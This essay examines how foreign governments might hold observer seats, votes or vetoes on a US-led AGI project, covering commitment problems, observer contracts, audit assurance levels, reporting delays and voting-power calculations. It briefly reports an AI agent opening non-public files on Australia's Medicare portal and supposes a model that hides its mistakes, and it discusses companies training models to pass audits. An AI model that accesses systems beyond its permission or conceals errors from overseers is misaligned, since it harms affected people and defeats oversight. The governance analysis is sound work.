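Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's model of a rising and a declining state helps explain why a rival might act early. The two states divide a territory worth 1. Suppose the rising state would win a war today with probability 0.5 and a later one with probability 0.8, and that war costs each side 0.1. The declining state can expect 0.4 from fighting today (1 − 0.5 − 0.1) but only 0.1 from fighting later. If it accepts a peaceful share of 0.4 today, the rising state can later force it down to 0.1. The declining state therefore has reason to attack now, even though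 a permanent even split would give each state 0.5 instead of the 0.4 it can expect from war. The rising state would gladly promise that split today but would have no reason to keep the promise later.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni argues that an institution can solve this problem if it fixes each side's share and is hard to escape. A seat for a rival on an AI project would have to do something similar. Observer status alone might make matters worse, because an observer who reported that the host was close to AGI would also be telling her government that it had little time left to act.

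### A promise that becomes easier to break

Friendly partners face a version of the same problem. Suppose one of them makes machines the host needs for its chips, and offers to keep supplying them in return for a seat with real influence. The two make this deal before AGI, and afterwards the host decides whether to keep its word. The numbers below are invented and measure value to the host.

Suppose that before AGI, the partner's cooperation is worth 30 to the host, and the host loses 5 to the delays and compromises that come with giving the partner a seat. After AGI, the host can do most things without help, so the partner's cooperation is worth only 5. The host then loses 20 by sharing decisions, because far more depends on them.

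| What the host does | Before AGI | After AGI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers no seat and gets no cooperation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grants a seat and respects it throughout | 30 − 5 = 25 | 5 − 20 = −15 | 10 |
| Grants a seat and ignores it after AGI | 30 − 5 = 25 | 0 | 25 |

The host does best by granting the seat now and ignoring it later. A partner that foresees this may refuse to cooperate, or ask for something it can use immediately, such as cash. If it refuses, the host gets 0 instead of 10, so the host also loses by being unable to make a believable promise.

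Now suppose the host faces a penalty if it ignores the seat. Keeping the promise is worth 10 in total and breaking it is worth 25 minus the penalty, so the host will keep it if the penalty is greater than 15. In general, the penalty plus the value of whatever the partner can still withhold must exceed what the host loses by sharing decisions. If the host still needed new machines after AGI, and the partner's cooperation was worth more than 20, the host would keep the promise without any penalty.

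A large penalty isn't enough to keep the host to its promise if the host might suffer it anyway. Suppose the partner has a switch that can shut down some of the host's data centres, and the host would lose 20 if the partner used it. An honest host loses 15 after AGI by respecting the seat. If there is more than a one-in-four chance that the partner will use the switch without good cause, the honest host's expected loss rises above 20, and it would be better off breaking the promise and accepting the punishment. The partner would therefore need to persuade the host that it would use the switch only if the host cheated.

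The simplest penalty for breaking a promise is a bad reputation, which makes other states less likely to believe the next one. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni thinks this penalty often works for minor economic agreements but not when a state's survival is at stake, because governments then care much less about future cooperation. Someone who expects AGI to bring overwhelming power would probably think that concern for its reputation wouldn't restrain the host either.

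She prefers arrangements that make leaving impossible or mean that a state would lose a lot by leaving. States can transfer resources to keep the balance of power from shifting, or combine their armed forces so that none can easily fight alone. They can also exchange "hostages", such as troops or valuable assets that would be stuck on the other side if cooperation ended. A data centre on a partner's territory could be a hostage, but its value as one would depend on how quickly the host could replace it. Benefits that would end with the institution can also help, but she regards them as a supplement to the other methods.

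MacAskill thinks a joint project is more likely if the host government expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, than if it expects AI to be about as important as electricity. Partners would make stronger threats, and the United States would be willing to give up more. But in that case partners would also lose their leverage faster once AGI arrived, so they may have the least reason to trust the promise of a seat when the host is most willing to make it.

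### What the host would risk

Every government that joins brings more people, offices and computer networks for spies to target. Klaus Fuchs, who passed secrets from the wartime atomic project to the Soviet Union, had joined the project as a member of the British mission. Under Forethought's plan to split the encrypted weights, nobody could use them unless two thirds of the founders agreed. A foreign representative could also read test results without having a copy of the model.

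These measures would make the weights harder to steal, but they wouldn't protect ideas. Someone who reads a plan for a better training method can remember it and describe it to her own government's engineers. The host could keep such plans from foreign members, but those members would then learn less from their seats. MacAskill also hopes that an international project would make the best American researchers more willing to join and to put up with strict security, which would offset some of the added risk.

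Admitting other states might also slow the project down. MacAskill worries that the extra bureaucracy could let competitors catch up, or lead to incompetent decisions that end in an AI takeover. But he also notes that pooled resources might give the project a larger lead, which would allow it to pause at dangerous moments. This only works if the partners contribute something substantial, such as chips or money. The delay also depends on what the host would do otherwise. If a domestic safety board already had to approve each major step, a foreign member might add only the days or weeks she needed to consult her government.

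Deadlock is a separate problem from delay, and its consequences depend on what the board is deciding. If the board can't agree to start a training run, the project stays where it is, but if it can't agree to withdraw a dangerous model, the model keeps running. The rules could therefore require a large majority to proceed but let a small minority order a temporary stop. In MacAskill's plan, the United States has 52% of the votes, so it can avoid deadlock on ordinary questions, but this deprives the partners of most of their influence.

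Foreign influence may be the hardest drawback to defend at home. Decisions about AGI could affect jobs, policing and war, which American voters and legislators expect to control. Voters also couldn't remove a foreign board member at an election, the way they can remove a president.

Deudney and Ikenberry acknowledge that foreign access to policy-making looks like a weakness to the American state, but argue that it strengthens the wider American-led system because allies with some influence are less likely to resist. Foreign governments and companies already lobby in Washington, and a formal seat would at least make some of that influence visible. But American officials can ignore a lobbyist and would have to obey a veto, so the argument is much stronger for observer status, or a small share of the votes, than for a right to block decisions.

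### The countries outside the club

Even a generous host would probably offer seats mainly to countries that have something it needs. Most countries have no chip industry and little money to invest in AI, so their interests would depend on the goodwill of a small group of mostly rich states.

Forethought defends a coalition of democracies on three grounds: the United States is unlikely to give up enough power for a global democracy, insisting on one might lead it to proceed alone, and a global body might be more inclined towards authoritarian rule. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of respondents said that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project.

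The remaining argument is about how many people have a say. Moving from one ruler to a coalition that represents 100 million people multiplies that number by 100 million, while moving from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion multiplies it by only about ten. The argument is reasonable if the aim is to avoid dictatorship or to include a variety of moral views, but it is much less reassuring to the billions left out, who may reasonably care more about being excluded than about the ratio.

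Forethought would offer outsiders benefits and assurances about their sovereignty, but is reluctant to give authoritarian governments much formal power. The assurances have the same problem as a partner's seat, because a country that has little to withhold before AGI will have even less afterwards. Outsiders would therefore need some other way to punish a broken promise. Coalition members could perhaps object on their behalf, but those members would share in the gains.

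### Washington's position in late 2026

The US government has shown little interest in sharing control. On 23 September 2026, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control". Anews reports that he encouraged each country to regulate AI for itself, and said that American safety measures left no reason to pause AI development or constrain it with new global structures. Earlier in the meeting, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic said that no single actor should dominate AI.

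Kratsios's reasons would also count against giving a few allies seats on an American project, although he was speaking about global governance and left room for international dialogue. According to MeriTalk, he said that the American people's representatives would "legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf" and told other governments to do the same for their own people. The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and would stay ahead. A government that believes this has less reason to offer seats in exchange for help.

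The United States does want help with supply chains. On 15 November, the State Department announced that the United States and nine partners had signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. VOA (2026) lists the partners as the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. All take part in Pax Silica, an American-led initiative begun in December 2025. The signatories promise to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology, and to protect the ports, energy systems and computer networks that the supply chains rely on.

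VOA's account of the declaration mentions no right to see test results or to vote on what American companies build. Washington is therefore getting some of the cooperation that partners might have exchanged for a seat, and giving them better protection for their supply chains in return. This may be a fair trade for a country mainly worried about smuggling or economic pressure from China, but it doesn't address concerns about what the United States will do with AGI.

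Pax Silica could also leave the partners with less bargaining power later. The State Department said at the launch that Pax Silica was meant to reduce "coercive dependencies", or reliance on suppliers that could use their position to pressure other countries. A partner that threatened to withhold chip-making machines until it got a seat would be such a supplier.

A few days before Trump and President Xi were due to meet, China's foreign ministry responded to the November declaration by saying it opposed closed and exclusive groups. Japan and South Korea signed the declaration, but VOA's list of signatories includes neither the Netherlands, home of ASML, nor Taiwan, home of TSMC, though both are important suppliers.

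## What would an observer learn?

An observer can't vote, so her value to her government lies in what she learns, which depends largely on the agreement that gave her the seat. Investors in private companies have long used such agreements, and a reluctant host state would probably start from something like their standard terms.

### Observers on company boards

A venture-capital fund that invests in a start-up without getting a board seat often asks to send an observer. Many American deals start from model contracts published by the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA). According to the law firm Nixon Peabody, observer rights let major investors attend board meetings without a vote and receive the meeting papers.

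The exceptions to an observer's access are wide. Under Holloway's *Example Observer Agreement*, the company may withhold any information, or send the observer out of any part of a meeting, if her access could weaken the confidentiality of legal advice, reveal trade secrets or create a conflict of interest. The same applies if she or the investor she represents is a competitor. Law Insider's *Common use of Observer Rights Clause in Contracts* reproduces very similar wording from contracts in use. In October 2025 the NVCA widened its exceptions for competitive harm and conflicts of interest.

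An AI project could use such a clause to exclude an ally's observer from nearly everything she came to see. A better training method is a trade secret, the host's lawyers would be advising on any risky deployment, and a country with its own AI companies is arguably a competitor.

The 2025 model contract also states that a company need not create new information for its investors. On these terms, an observer could ask for the results of a test for biological-weapons knowledge, but she couldn't insist that anyone run the test if nobody had. Major investors have a separate right to inspect books, records and premises during business hours, which an ally would also want.

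Directors owe the company fiduciary duties of care and loyalty. Observers usually don't, and Morrison Foerster's *Common Provisions in Venture Capital Term Sheets* gives this as the reason companies may exclude them. Holloway's clause brings an observer's duties closer to a director's by requiring her to keep what she learns confidential and treat it "in a fiduciary manner". An ally's observer who signed this might be unable to brief the government that sent her, so the agreement would have to specify whom she may tell.

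In 2019 a federal appeals court considered how closely an observer resembles a director. Tibet Pharmaceuticals had sold shares to the public without disclosing that the Chinese business behind it had defaulted on a loan. Investors sued after the share price collapsed, and the defendants included two board observers chosen by the investment bank handling the sale. US securities law makes directors, and people "performing similar functions", liable for such omissions almost regardless of fault. The company had warned in its share documents that the observers might "significantly influence" the board's decisions.

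Hardiman (2019), in *Obasi Investment Ltd v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals, Inc*, wrote for the majority that the board observers were not similar to directors. They couldn't vote, their loyalty was to the bank, and shareholders couldn't remove them. Any influence they had over the board, even if significant, was not a power that anyone had granted them. Judge Cowen dissented, pointing out that the law requires similar functions, not identical ones. The ruling covers only one provision of securities law. Kirkland & Ellis' *M&A Update* (2019) treated it as a reminder that observers' rights and obligations remain unsettled, and advised companies and investors to address them at the outset.

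Hardiman's point about loyalty applies more strongly to a foreign observer. The observer's government would send her because she is loyal to it, and the host would hesitate to tell her much for the same reason.

The best-known observer at an AI company came from Microsoft. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft, its largest investor, found out only shortly before the public did. Altman was back within days, and Microsoft received a non-voting seat on the board. It gave the seat up in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining its ties with OpenAI. Microsoft could do without the seat because it supplied OpenAI's computing power and had rights to use its models, which gave it other ways of knowing what the company was doing. Most allied governments would not have those other ways of following a national project.

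### The American rule on foreign observers

US law already treats a foreign observer as a possible security problem. In 2019 the Treasury Department proposed extending reviews by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) to certain investments that bring no control, and the extended rules have applied to deals since February 2020. Under section 800.211 of the regulations, which CustomsMobile reproduces as they stood in February 2026, an investment in a sensitive business is open to review if it gives the foreigner any of the following:

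- access to important technical information that is not public;
- a seat on the board, observer rights there, or the right to nominate someone;
- involvement, other than by voting shares, in decisions about critical technologies, sensitive personal data or critical infrastructure.

eCFR's *Specific clarification for investment funds*, the government's online text as of 9 July 2026, still relies on this list and mentions board observers in its example. The definition of involvement is broad enough to include giving advice to a decision-maker, so an observer who spoke up in meetings might qualify under two headings. Lawyers draft with this in mind. NVCA's *Model ROFRA* (2026), a standard agreement on sales of shares, includes observer rights in its list of terms that can trigger a review.

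The rule exempts the governments of a few close allies from review, except for investments that could give them control. CFIUS's *Current Excepted Foreign States* lists Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, all of which MacAskill wants as founders of Intelsat for AGI. The other four founders he proposes, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are not listed. A British government investment that came with an observer seat could therefore avoid a review that a Japanese one would face.

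An example in the regulations suggests how little a host could tell an observer without giving away technical information. A foreign fund invests in a company developing a critical technology, and the company promises to notify the fund when it completes a prototype, without technical details. That notice doesn't count as technical information. The AI equivalent would be a message that a training run had finished, which is of little use to an ally that wants to know what the model can do. Test results fall between that notice and technical details, because they can show that a model finds software vulnerabilities better than any human expert without explaining how to build it.

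An investment under review can also still be approved, and the rule covers only investments. It would not apply if a treaty gave a foreign state an observer without the state buying shares, though other security rules can keep even a foreign director away from classified work.

### What she would need to see

A useful observer would follow at least seven things. The table shows where she could find each and how a host might mislead her about it.

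| What she needs to know | Board papers | Presence on site | Independent testing | How the host could mislead her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the project uses its computing power | Totals for each project | Number of chips, electricity use | Little, without secure logs from the chips | Label training as customer use, or leave out a data centre |
| Which training runs it plans | Runs that need board approval | Engineers' preparations and gossip | Nothing, since no model exists yet | Split one run into several small ones |
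| Test results before internal deployment | Usually a summary | The tests themselves, and the staff who run them | The model's abilities, at first hand | Select the good results, or supply a weaker version |
| The written rules for model behaviour | The full text | How staff interpret it | Whether the model follows it in the cases tested | Keep different rules for internal or government versions |
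| Who can reach the model weights | A list of people and roles | Access logs, locks and guards | Whether a hired team can break in | Omit copies held elsewhere |
| Military and intelligence uses | Whatever the host declassifies | Very little, if the work happens elsewhere | What the model could do, but not what anyone uses it for | Move the work to a separate classified network |
| Incidents | A report, after some delay | Early rumours and staff accounts | Whether the fault recurs | Call the incident minor, or avoid looking for it |

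The record of computing power is probably the best place to start, because it can reveal gaps in the other six. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this compute accounting. If a company can't account for its computing power, it may not understand its own activities or may be trying to mislead its auditors.

The record has to be more accurate as the project grows. Suppose a project has 100,000 chips, each of which performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Over 90 days they can carry out about 3 × 10^26 operations. A secret run of 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 order, would use almost a third of that, and an observer could hardly miss it if the record were kept honestly. With a million chips, the same run would use only about 3% of the total, which the host could attribute to maintenance and rounding.

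Test results can mislead even when they are correct. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which auditors examine the best-behaved system and overlook a riskier one. A developer has many versions of its models, and the versions staff use internally may have broader permissions than the public product. An observer should therefore ask for a list of all the models in use before reading the results for any one. She should also ask whether the tested version had its safety filters on, since auditors need to test the model without them to judge the worst case.

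Behavioural rules are easier to obtain. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, gives OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution as examples and recommends that Congress require such documents from every frontier developer. However, the public text may not apply to the versions of a model that the host's own agencies use, which an ally would care about most.

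An observer would need to be on site to assess the security of the weights. A company can protect its public product well and still leave its training systems or stored weights exposed, and thieves have already taken AI research from at least two frontier companies, according to Brundage and colleagues. An observer who lived near the data centre, as some arms-control monitors have lived beside missile plants, could watch who came and went but couldn't see someone copying a file.

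Military and intelligence uses are the hardest to observe, and for many allies they matter most. A finished model can run on a classified network outside the project, and testing the model does not show what its users ask it to do. An ally would learn more about these uses from its existing defence and intelligence ties with the host than from a seat on the project's board.

Staff can also expose a false report. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a channel through which engineers could dispute a safety decision anonymously, with a surrogate speaking for them. Brundage and colleagues suggest paying whistleblowers who disclose hidden computing power. If the host allowed engineers to take such complaints to the observer, she could learn things that officials did not intend to tell her. Few hosts would let foreigners hear these complaints, and the host could prosecute an engineer who revealed classified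 work.

### How deep an outside check can go

Brundage and colleagues sort audits of AI companies into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). In an AAL-1 audit, a small team tests one system for a few weeks or months. The team works mostly through an interface similar to the one customers use, although it can switch off some safety filters and see several versions of the model. It can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests. It relies on what the company tells it for much of the rest, so it would not notice an undisclosed training run or deliberate concealment.

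An AAL-2 audit lasts months at least. Auditors interview staff, read decision records and full safety cases, check samples of training logs, and repeat some of the company's own tests. They can discover that the company reported only its favourable results or ignored its own policy. But they assume that the parts they didn't sample resemble the parts they did, and that nobody is actively deceiving them.

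AAL-3 auditors have years of continuous oversight, full access to the models and authority to examine anything. They should catch most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs if the compute accounting is good enough. AAL-4 would add tamper-evident logs, physical checks on the chips, unannounced inspections and several independently chosen teams. Auditors should then detect even fairly small hidden runs by a well-funded developer trying to conceal them.

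The costs are modest for a government. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. Technology is the larger obstacle. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon. Later in 2026, Fist and colleagues wrote that no technology for verifying AI agreements was mature, and that by some optimistic measures barely 50 people in the world were working on it.

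An observer who only attends board meetings would know less about the models than an AAL-1 auditor, because she would run no tests. She might know more about the people in charge, because she would hear which members had doubts about a deployment and how the chair answered them, while an auditor would read in the minutes that the board approved it. She could also tell her government which questions nobody asked.

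The assurance level a foreign state needs depends on how much it trusts the host. AAL-2 might satisfy an ally that worries about carelessness but does not expect the host to lie. A rival would expect deception. Brundage and colleagues write that a very sceptical party would still not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high, and they suggest that AAL-4 may ultimately be necessary for verifying safety cooperation between the United States and China. By their timetable, if a seat for China had been agreed in 2026, the tools needed to make its observer's reports believable in Beijing would not yet have existed.

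Some access problems have partial solutions. Auditors can work on the company's premises, on its devices, or in a secure computing environment that hides the company's secrets from the auditors and their tests from the company, which could otherwise train its model to pass them. A rule from financial auditing may be just as useful. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, which means treating the refusal as evidence against the company. An ally could ask for the same rule in its observer agreement, so that it could learn at least something from a missing document. Export controls are harder to get around, because they may forbid foreign nationals from seeing some of the information even when the company is willing to show it.

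### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to giving outside evaluators a place inside the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, both companies signed the White House accord, which includes external auditors or evaluators but gives foreign governments no role.

An embedded evaluator could be better placed than a board observer to see how a project works from day to day, depending on the terms of his role. An ally would want to know who pays him, who can dismiss him, and whether he can examine models that only staff use. For AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues would require that his pay come from someone other than the company. The evaluator would also need permission to speak to the ally, since a confidentiality agreement with the company could prevent him from sharing what he learns.

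Fist and colleagues propose that CAISI, the US government body that tests AI models, station staff inside frontier companies to follow major research projects, internal deployments and the handling of risk. These staff would be American officials reporting to Washington, which would decide what to pass on to allies.

Foreign institutes have had some technical access. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial in which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, used software from the non-profit OpenMined to run an evaluation that protected both sides' secrets. The software ran on Nvidia chips with secure enclaves, which keep data hidden even from the machine's operator. The trials had so far involved only small systems not in commercial use. The method could eventually let a British official test an American model without either government seeing the other's most sensitive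 material, though the company would still choose which model to provide.

### What quarterly papers would have shown

Even accurate papers may reach an observer too late. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research "led" by its model Claude had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. An ally would most want to hear about this kind of change, since it bears on how soon AI might improve itself with little human help.

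Suppose an observer received quarterly papers one month after each quarter ended, with the figure for the quarter's last month. Anthropic's two figures don't show what happened in between, so the table gives two invented paths from 1% in February to 26% in August. On one path, the share rises by the same number of percentage points each month, and on the other it grows by the same factor.

| Papers arrive | Month they describe | Equal points each month | Equal factor each month |
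|---|---|---|---|
| End of April | March | 5% | 2% |
| End of July | June | 18% | 9% |
| End of October | September | 30% | 45% |

At the end of August, when the true share was 26%, her most recent figure would have been 18% or 9%. If she had only the 2% and 9% figures and drew a straight line through them, she would have expected about 14% in August, roughly half the real number. She couldn't have told from two points what kind of growth it was.

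She would still have been ahead of the public for most of this period, because in July she would have had clear evidence of a rise that Anthropic didn't publish until September. From September until her next papers were due at the end of October, the public would have been ahead of her, because anyone could read the August figure.

If papers come every *T* months and describe a month that ended *d* months earlier, the observer's latest figure is between *d* and *T* + *d* months old, which here means up to four months. A share that grows by a factor of 26 in six months doubles about every 1.3 months, so over four months it would grow almost ninefold. If papers came monthly, a week after the month ended, the share could at most roughly double before the next paper reached her. Such growth can't last, since a share can't exceed 100%, but an observer most needs recent figures in the months before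 it slows.

Hastings-Woodhouse would add reports triggered by events to the regular ones. Suppose the agreement required notice within a week whenever the share passed 5%, 10% or 20%. If the share grew by the same factor each month, it would have passed 10% in early July. The observer would have heard by mid-July, about two weeks before her quarterly papers showed 9%. She would have heard about 20% in the second half of August, when the latest figure in her papers was still 9%. Triggers should be set low. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a substantial buffer between the abilities that engineers must report and those that would halt the project, so that a report arrives while there is still a decision to make.

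The host would also control the measurement. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led, and a project could change the definition of "leads" just before reaching a threshold. To check for this, an observer would need the underlying ratings or a sample of the work. Someone would also have to think of the measure early enough. In February, when Claude led less than 1% of the work, the board's papers might not have mentioned the share.

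For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system the US set up in 1959 to send critical intelligence to the President and other senior officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time a report took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Adding an allied capital to the recipients would be technically simple, but the host would have to accept that the ally might learn of a dangerous model almost as soon as the host's own leaders did.

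### The Medicare portal

Australia learned about one incident without having a seat on any frontier AI project. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government was told on 10 September, ten to fifteen weeks later.

An Australian observer who received the quarterly papers described above might have known about the intrusion by the end of July, about six weeks before her government did, if OpenAI had noticed it in time and considered it serious enough to report. If the company had noticed it only in August, the papers would not have reported it until the end of October, seven weeks after her government found out.

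Being on site might not have helped an observer much either. An agent can visit thousands of websites in a day, and the observer would have had to search its logs for Australian addresses or persuade someone else to do so. The portal's access records may have been a better source, if Australian officials had known what to look for.

A duty to report incidents quickly would deal with this problem more directly. Fist and colleagues describe the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, which would give developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, including those involving models they use only internally. The reports would go to the US government, so Australia would still depend on Washington to pass them on. An agreement could require the company to notify the affected country at the same time. Australia could ask for that without an observer, and the United States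 would probably find it easier to grant. But the notifications would cover only incidents the company had found, not what the project planned to build next.

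## How much power does a vote or a veto give?

An ally that learns what the project will build next may want to change the plan, which requires a vote or a veto. How much power either gives depends less on how many votes the ally holds than on how the board counts votes and what happens to the project if the board can't agree.

### Starting and stopping

In 1971 the sociologist James Coleman distinguished the power to prevent a decision from the power to bring one about. *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices* (Leech, 2002) explains how he measured them. A body's *n* members can vote yes or no in 2^*n* combinations. Coleman's method counts the *w* combinations in which the proposal passes, and the *h* of those that would fail if one particular member switched to no.

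- Her power to prevent action is *h* / *w*, the share of successful votes that she could have defeated.
- Her power to initiate action is *h* / (2^*n* − *w*), the share of failed votes that she could have rescued.

A member's power to block a decision and its power to pass one are normally equal under a simple majority, but can differ greatly under a supermajority. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) requires 85% of the votes to amend its rules. In 1999 the United States had about 17%, so it could block an amendment alone but needed the support of many other members to pass one. Leech also finds that the United States had considerably more power over the IMF's ordinary decisions than 17% suggests, and that the supermajority rules limited that power.

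A supermajority rule favors whatever is already happening, so it matters whether an AI project needs the votes to keep using a model or to stop. Suppose six of nine members must agree before a new model may do AI research, and they do. A month later, tests show that the model hides its mistakes, and a partner proposes withdrawing it. If withdrawal also needs six votes, any four members can keep the model running, just as any four could have stopped it from starting. Partners could solve this by making each approval expire after, say, 30 days, so that keeping the model running would take six votes.

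The decision rule also determines whether silence counts as consent. Lockwood Payton (2010) explains in *Consensus Procedures in International Organizations* that a proposal at the World Trade Organization passes by consensus unless a member present at the meeting formally objects. Under that rule, if the United States and four partners supported an internal deployment while four other partners were still waiting for instructions from home, the deployment would be approved unless a partner at the meeting formally objected.

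| Rule | All four stay silent | One of the four objects |
|---|---|---|
| Six of nine members must consent | Fails, with 5 of 9 | Fails, with 5 of 9 |
| Two thirds of members voting must consent | Passes, with 5 of 5 | Passes, with 5 of 6 |
| The project proceeds unless a member objects | Passes | Fails |

The last rule gives every member a veto, but a representative can use it only if she is in the room and knows enough to object. A host that sent out the papers late would often get its way. Under the first rule, however, the host would have to answer questions until a sixth member was satisfied.

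### How often a vote decides the result

A voter's power can differ greatly from its share of the votes. Suppose three shareholders have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. It passes only if the largest shareholder and at least one of the others support it. The shareholder with 49 votes therefore has the same power as the shareholder with 1.

The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures a member's voting power as the share of all combinations of the others' votes in which her own vote would decide the result. The largest shareholder is decisive in three of the four combinations and the other two in one each, so their indices are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4. Some writers rescale these figures to add up to 1, but the unscaled version is clearer because it is the chance that a member's vote decides the result if everyone else votes by tossing a coin.

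The index assumes that governments vote at random, which they do not. Leech defends the assumption as a way to study the voting rule itself, since every member has the right to vote either way. The index is therefore a good measure of the power a treaty gives a partner on paper, but it does not reliably predict how often the partner will get its way.

### The Intelsat plan under three rules

In Forethought's plan for an "Intelsat for AGI", the United States has 52% of the equity and eight partner founders share 15%. The calculations below assume that the partners hold equal shares, a little under 2% each. They also assume at first that only the nine founders vote.

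Most decisions need a simple majority. The United States holds a majority by itself, so its vote is decisive in all 256 combinations of the partners' votes, and every partner's power index is zero.

The plan's summary requires major decisions to have two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. While only founders vote, the United States can meet the first requirement alone, because it holds 52 of the 67 votes (77.6%) and its partners hold the other 15. The partners therefore depend entirely on the second requirement to restrain it.

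With both requirements in force, a proposal passes if the United States and at least five of the eight partners support it. There are 56 ways to choose five partners from eight, 28 to choose six, 8 to choose seven and 1 to choose all eight, or 93 in total. The United States is therefore decisive in 93 of the 256 possible combinations of the other eight votes, or 36%. A partner is decisive when the United States and exactly four of the other seven partners vote yes, which happens in 35 of 256 combinations, or 14%.

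| Rule, with only founders voting | United States decisive | Each partner decisive | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority of votes | 256 of 256 | 0 of 256 | The United States |
| Two thirds of votes | 256 of 256 | 0 of 256 | The United States |
| Two thirds of votes and six of nine founders | 93 of 256 | 35 of 256 | The United States, or any four partners |

For a country with 2% of the equity, 14% is a lot, but almost all of this power is the power to block. By Coleman's measures, a partner could have defeated 38% of successful proposals (35 of 93) and rescued only 8% of failed ones (35 of 419). The United States could have defeated all of the successful proposals and rescued 22% of the failed ones. Even if all eight partners voted for an extra safety test, the United States could block it.

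Friendly partners would also decide the result less often than the index suggests. Suppose the United States supports a proposal. If each partner is equally likely to vote yes or no, a given partner decides the result 27% of the time (35 of 128). If each partner instead votes yes 80% of the time, that share falls to 11%, and the proposal passes about 94% of the time. The partners' rights would then be valuable mainly for the rare proposal that alarmed several of them at once.

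### Two thirds of what?

The draft treaty in Forethought's plan omits the requirement for six founders' consent, even for amendments. If partners signed it as it stands, then while only the founders voted, the United States could release a model's weights, choose the lab or rewrite the treaty without any partner's agreement, and the partners' votes would never change the outcome. The draft also omits the kill switches and the splitting of the model weights, which the summary presents as protection against an American takeover. These omissions may well be oversights in a work-in-progress note.

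The draft also doesn't specify what the two thirds is a share of. Vermeule (2005), in *Absolute Voting Rules*, points out that a voting rule is incomplete until it answers the question "a majority of what?" In December 1803, 22 of the 34 US senators voted for the Twelfth Amendment, 10 voted against and two did not vote. The 22 were more than two thirds of those voting but less than two thirds of the Senate, and the amendment became part of the Constitution.

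The difference would be much larger on the AI project. If a major decision needed two thirds of all equity, including unsold and non-voting shares, it would need 66.7 votes out of 100, and the nine founders have 67. Until others joined, any founder with more than a third of a percentage point could block every major decision, so the rule would nearly require unanimity. If the decision needed two thirds of the votes cast, the United States could make it alone.

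Selling shares to other countries would dilute the American majority, but selling them to companies would not, because companies get no votes. The plan doesn't specify whether the 10 points reserved for countries in good standing carry votes. The table shows the American share of votes cast once the project has sold all 23 points on offer, depending on how many of those points companies buy.

| Points bought by companies | US share if the reserved 10 points carry votes | US share if they do not |
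|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.0% | 57.8% |
| 6 | 55.3% | 61.9% |
| 12 | 59.1% | 66.7% |
| 18 | 63.4% | 72.2% |
| 23 | 67.5% | 77.6% |

The United States alone reaches two thirds of the votes when companies hold 22 points in the first case (52 of 78 votes) and when they hold only 12 in the second. American technology companies could probably afford to buy that much, and would have a commercial reason to do so even if the US government didn't ask them to.

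China's position would depend heavily on which version the founders adopted. Suppose it bought all 23 points and the reserved shares carried no votes, so that a major decision needed 60 votes out of 90. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China could pass anything together without any partner's vote. China's vote would be decisive in 32% of combinations and each partner's in 7%. If the consent of six founders were also required, each partner's figure would return to 14% and China's would be zero, because the United States and any five partners would already have 61 votes. China would then have no power over any decision, despite having a seat on the board of governors and more equity than the eight partners combined.

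### Supermajorities and exit clauses

Posner and Sykes (2014) argue in *Voting Rules in International Organizations* that it is hard to design a voting system that both allows efficient decisions and protects members' interests. A larger required majority slows decisions, because more states must agree, but means that fewer states can be outvoted. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal review that relies partly on conversations with language models, estimates that about 20% of intergovernmental organisations used weighted voting after the Second World War. Powerful states tend to like weighted voting, and it is common in development banks. Security organisations more often require unanimity, so partners that saw AGI mainly as a military matter would have good precedents for asking for unanimity.

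Strong states sometimes agree to such limits because they want weaker states to join. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans (2024), in *Insuring the Weak*, studied the founding treaties of international organisations from 1945 to 2005. They found that how power was distributed among the founders affected whether a treaty protected weaker states, and that the two main protections, a veto and a right to leave, tended to substitute for each other. Their later article, *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, reports exit clauses in 41% of treaties requiring unanimity, 57% of those with one vote per state and majority rule, and 77% of those with weighted voting.

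The IMF is the main example. Small countries feared in 1944 that the large ones would outvote them, so the founders let any member withdraw. An adviser to the US State Department thought the possibility of withdrawal "acts as a brake" on the larger voters.

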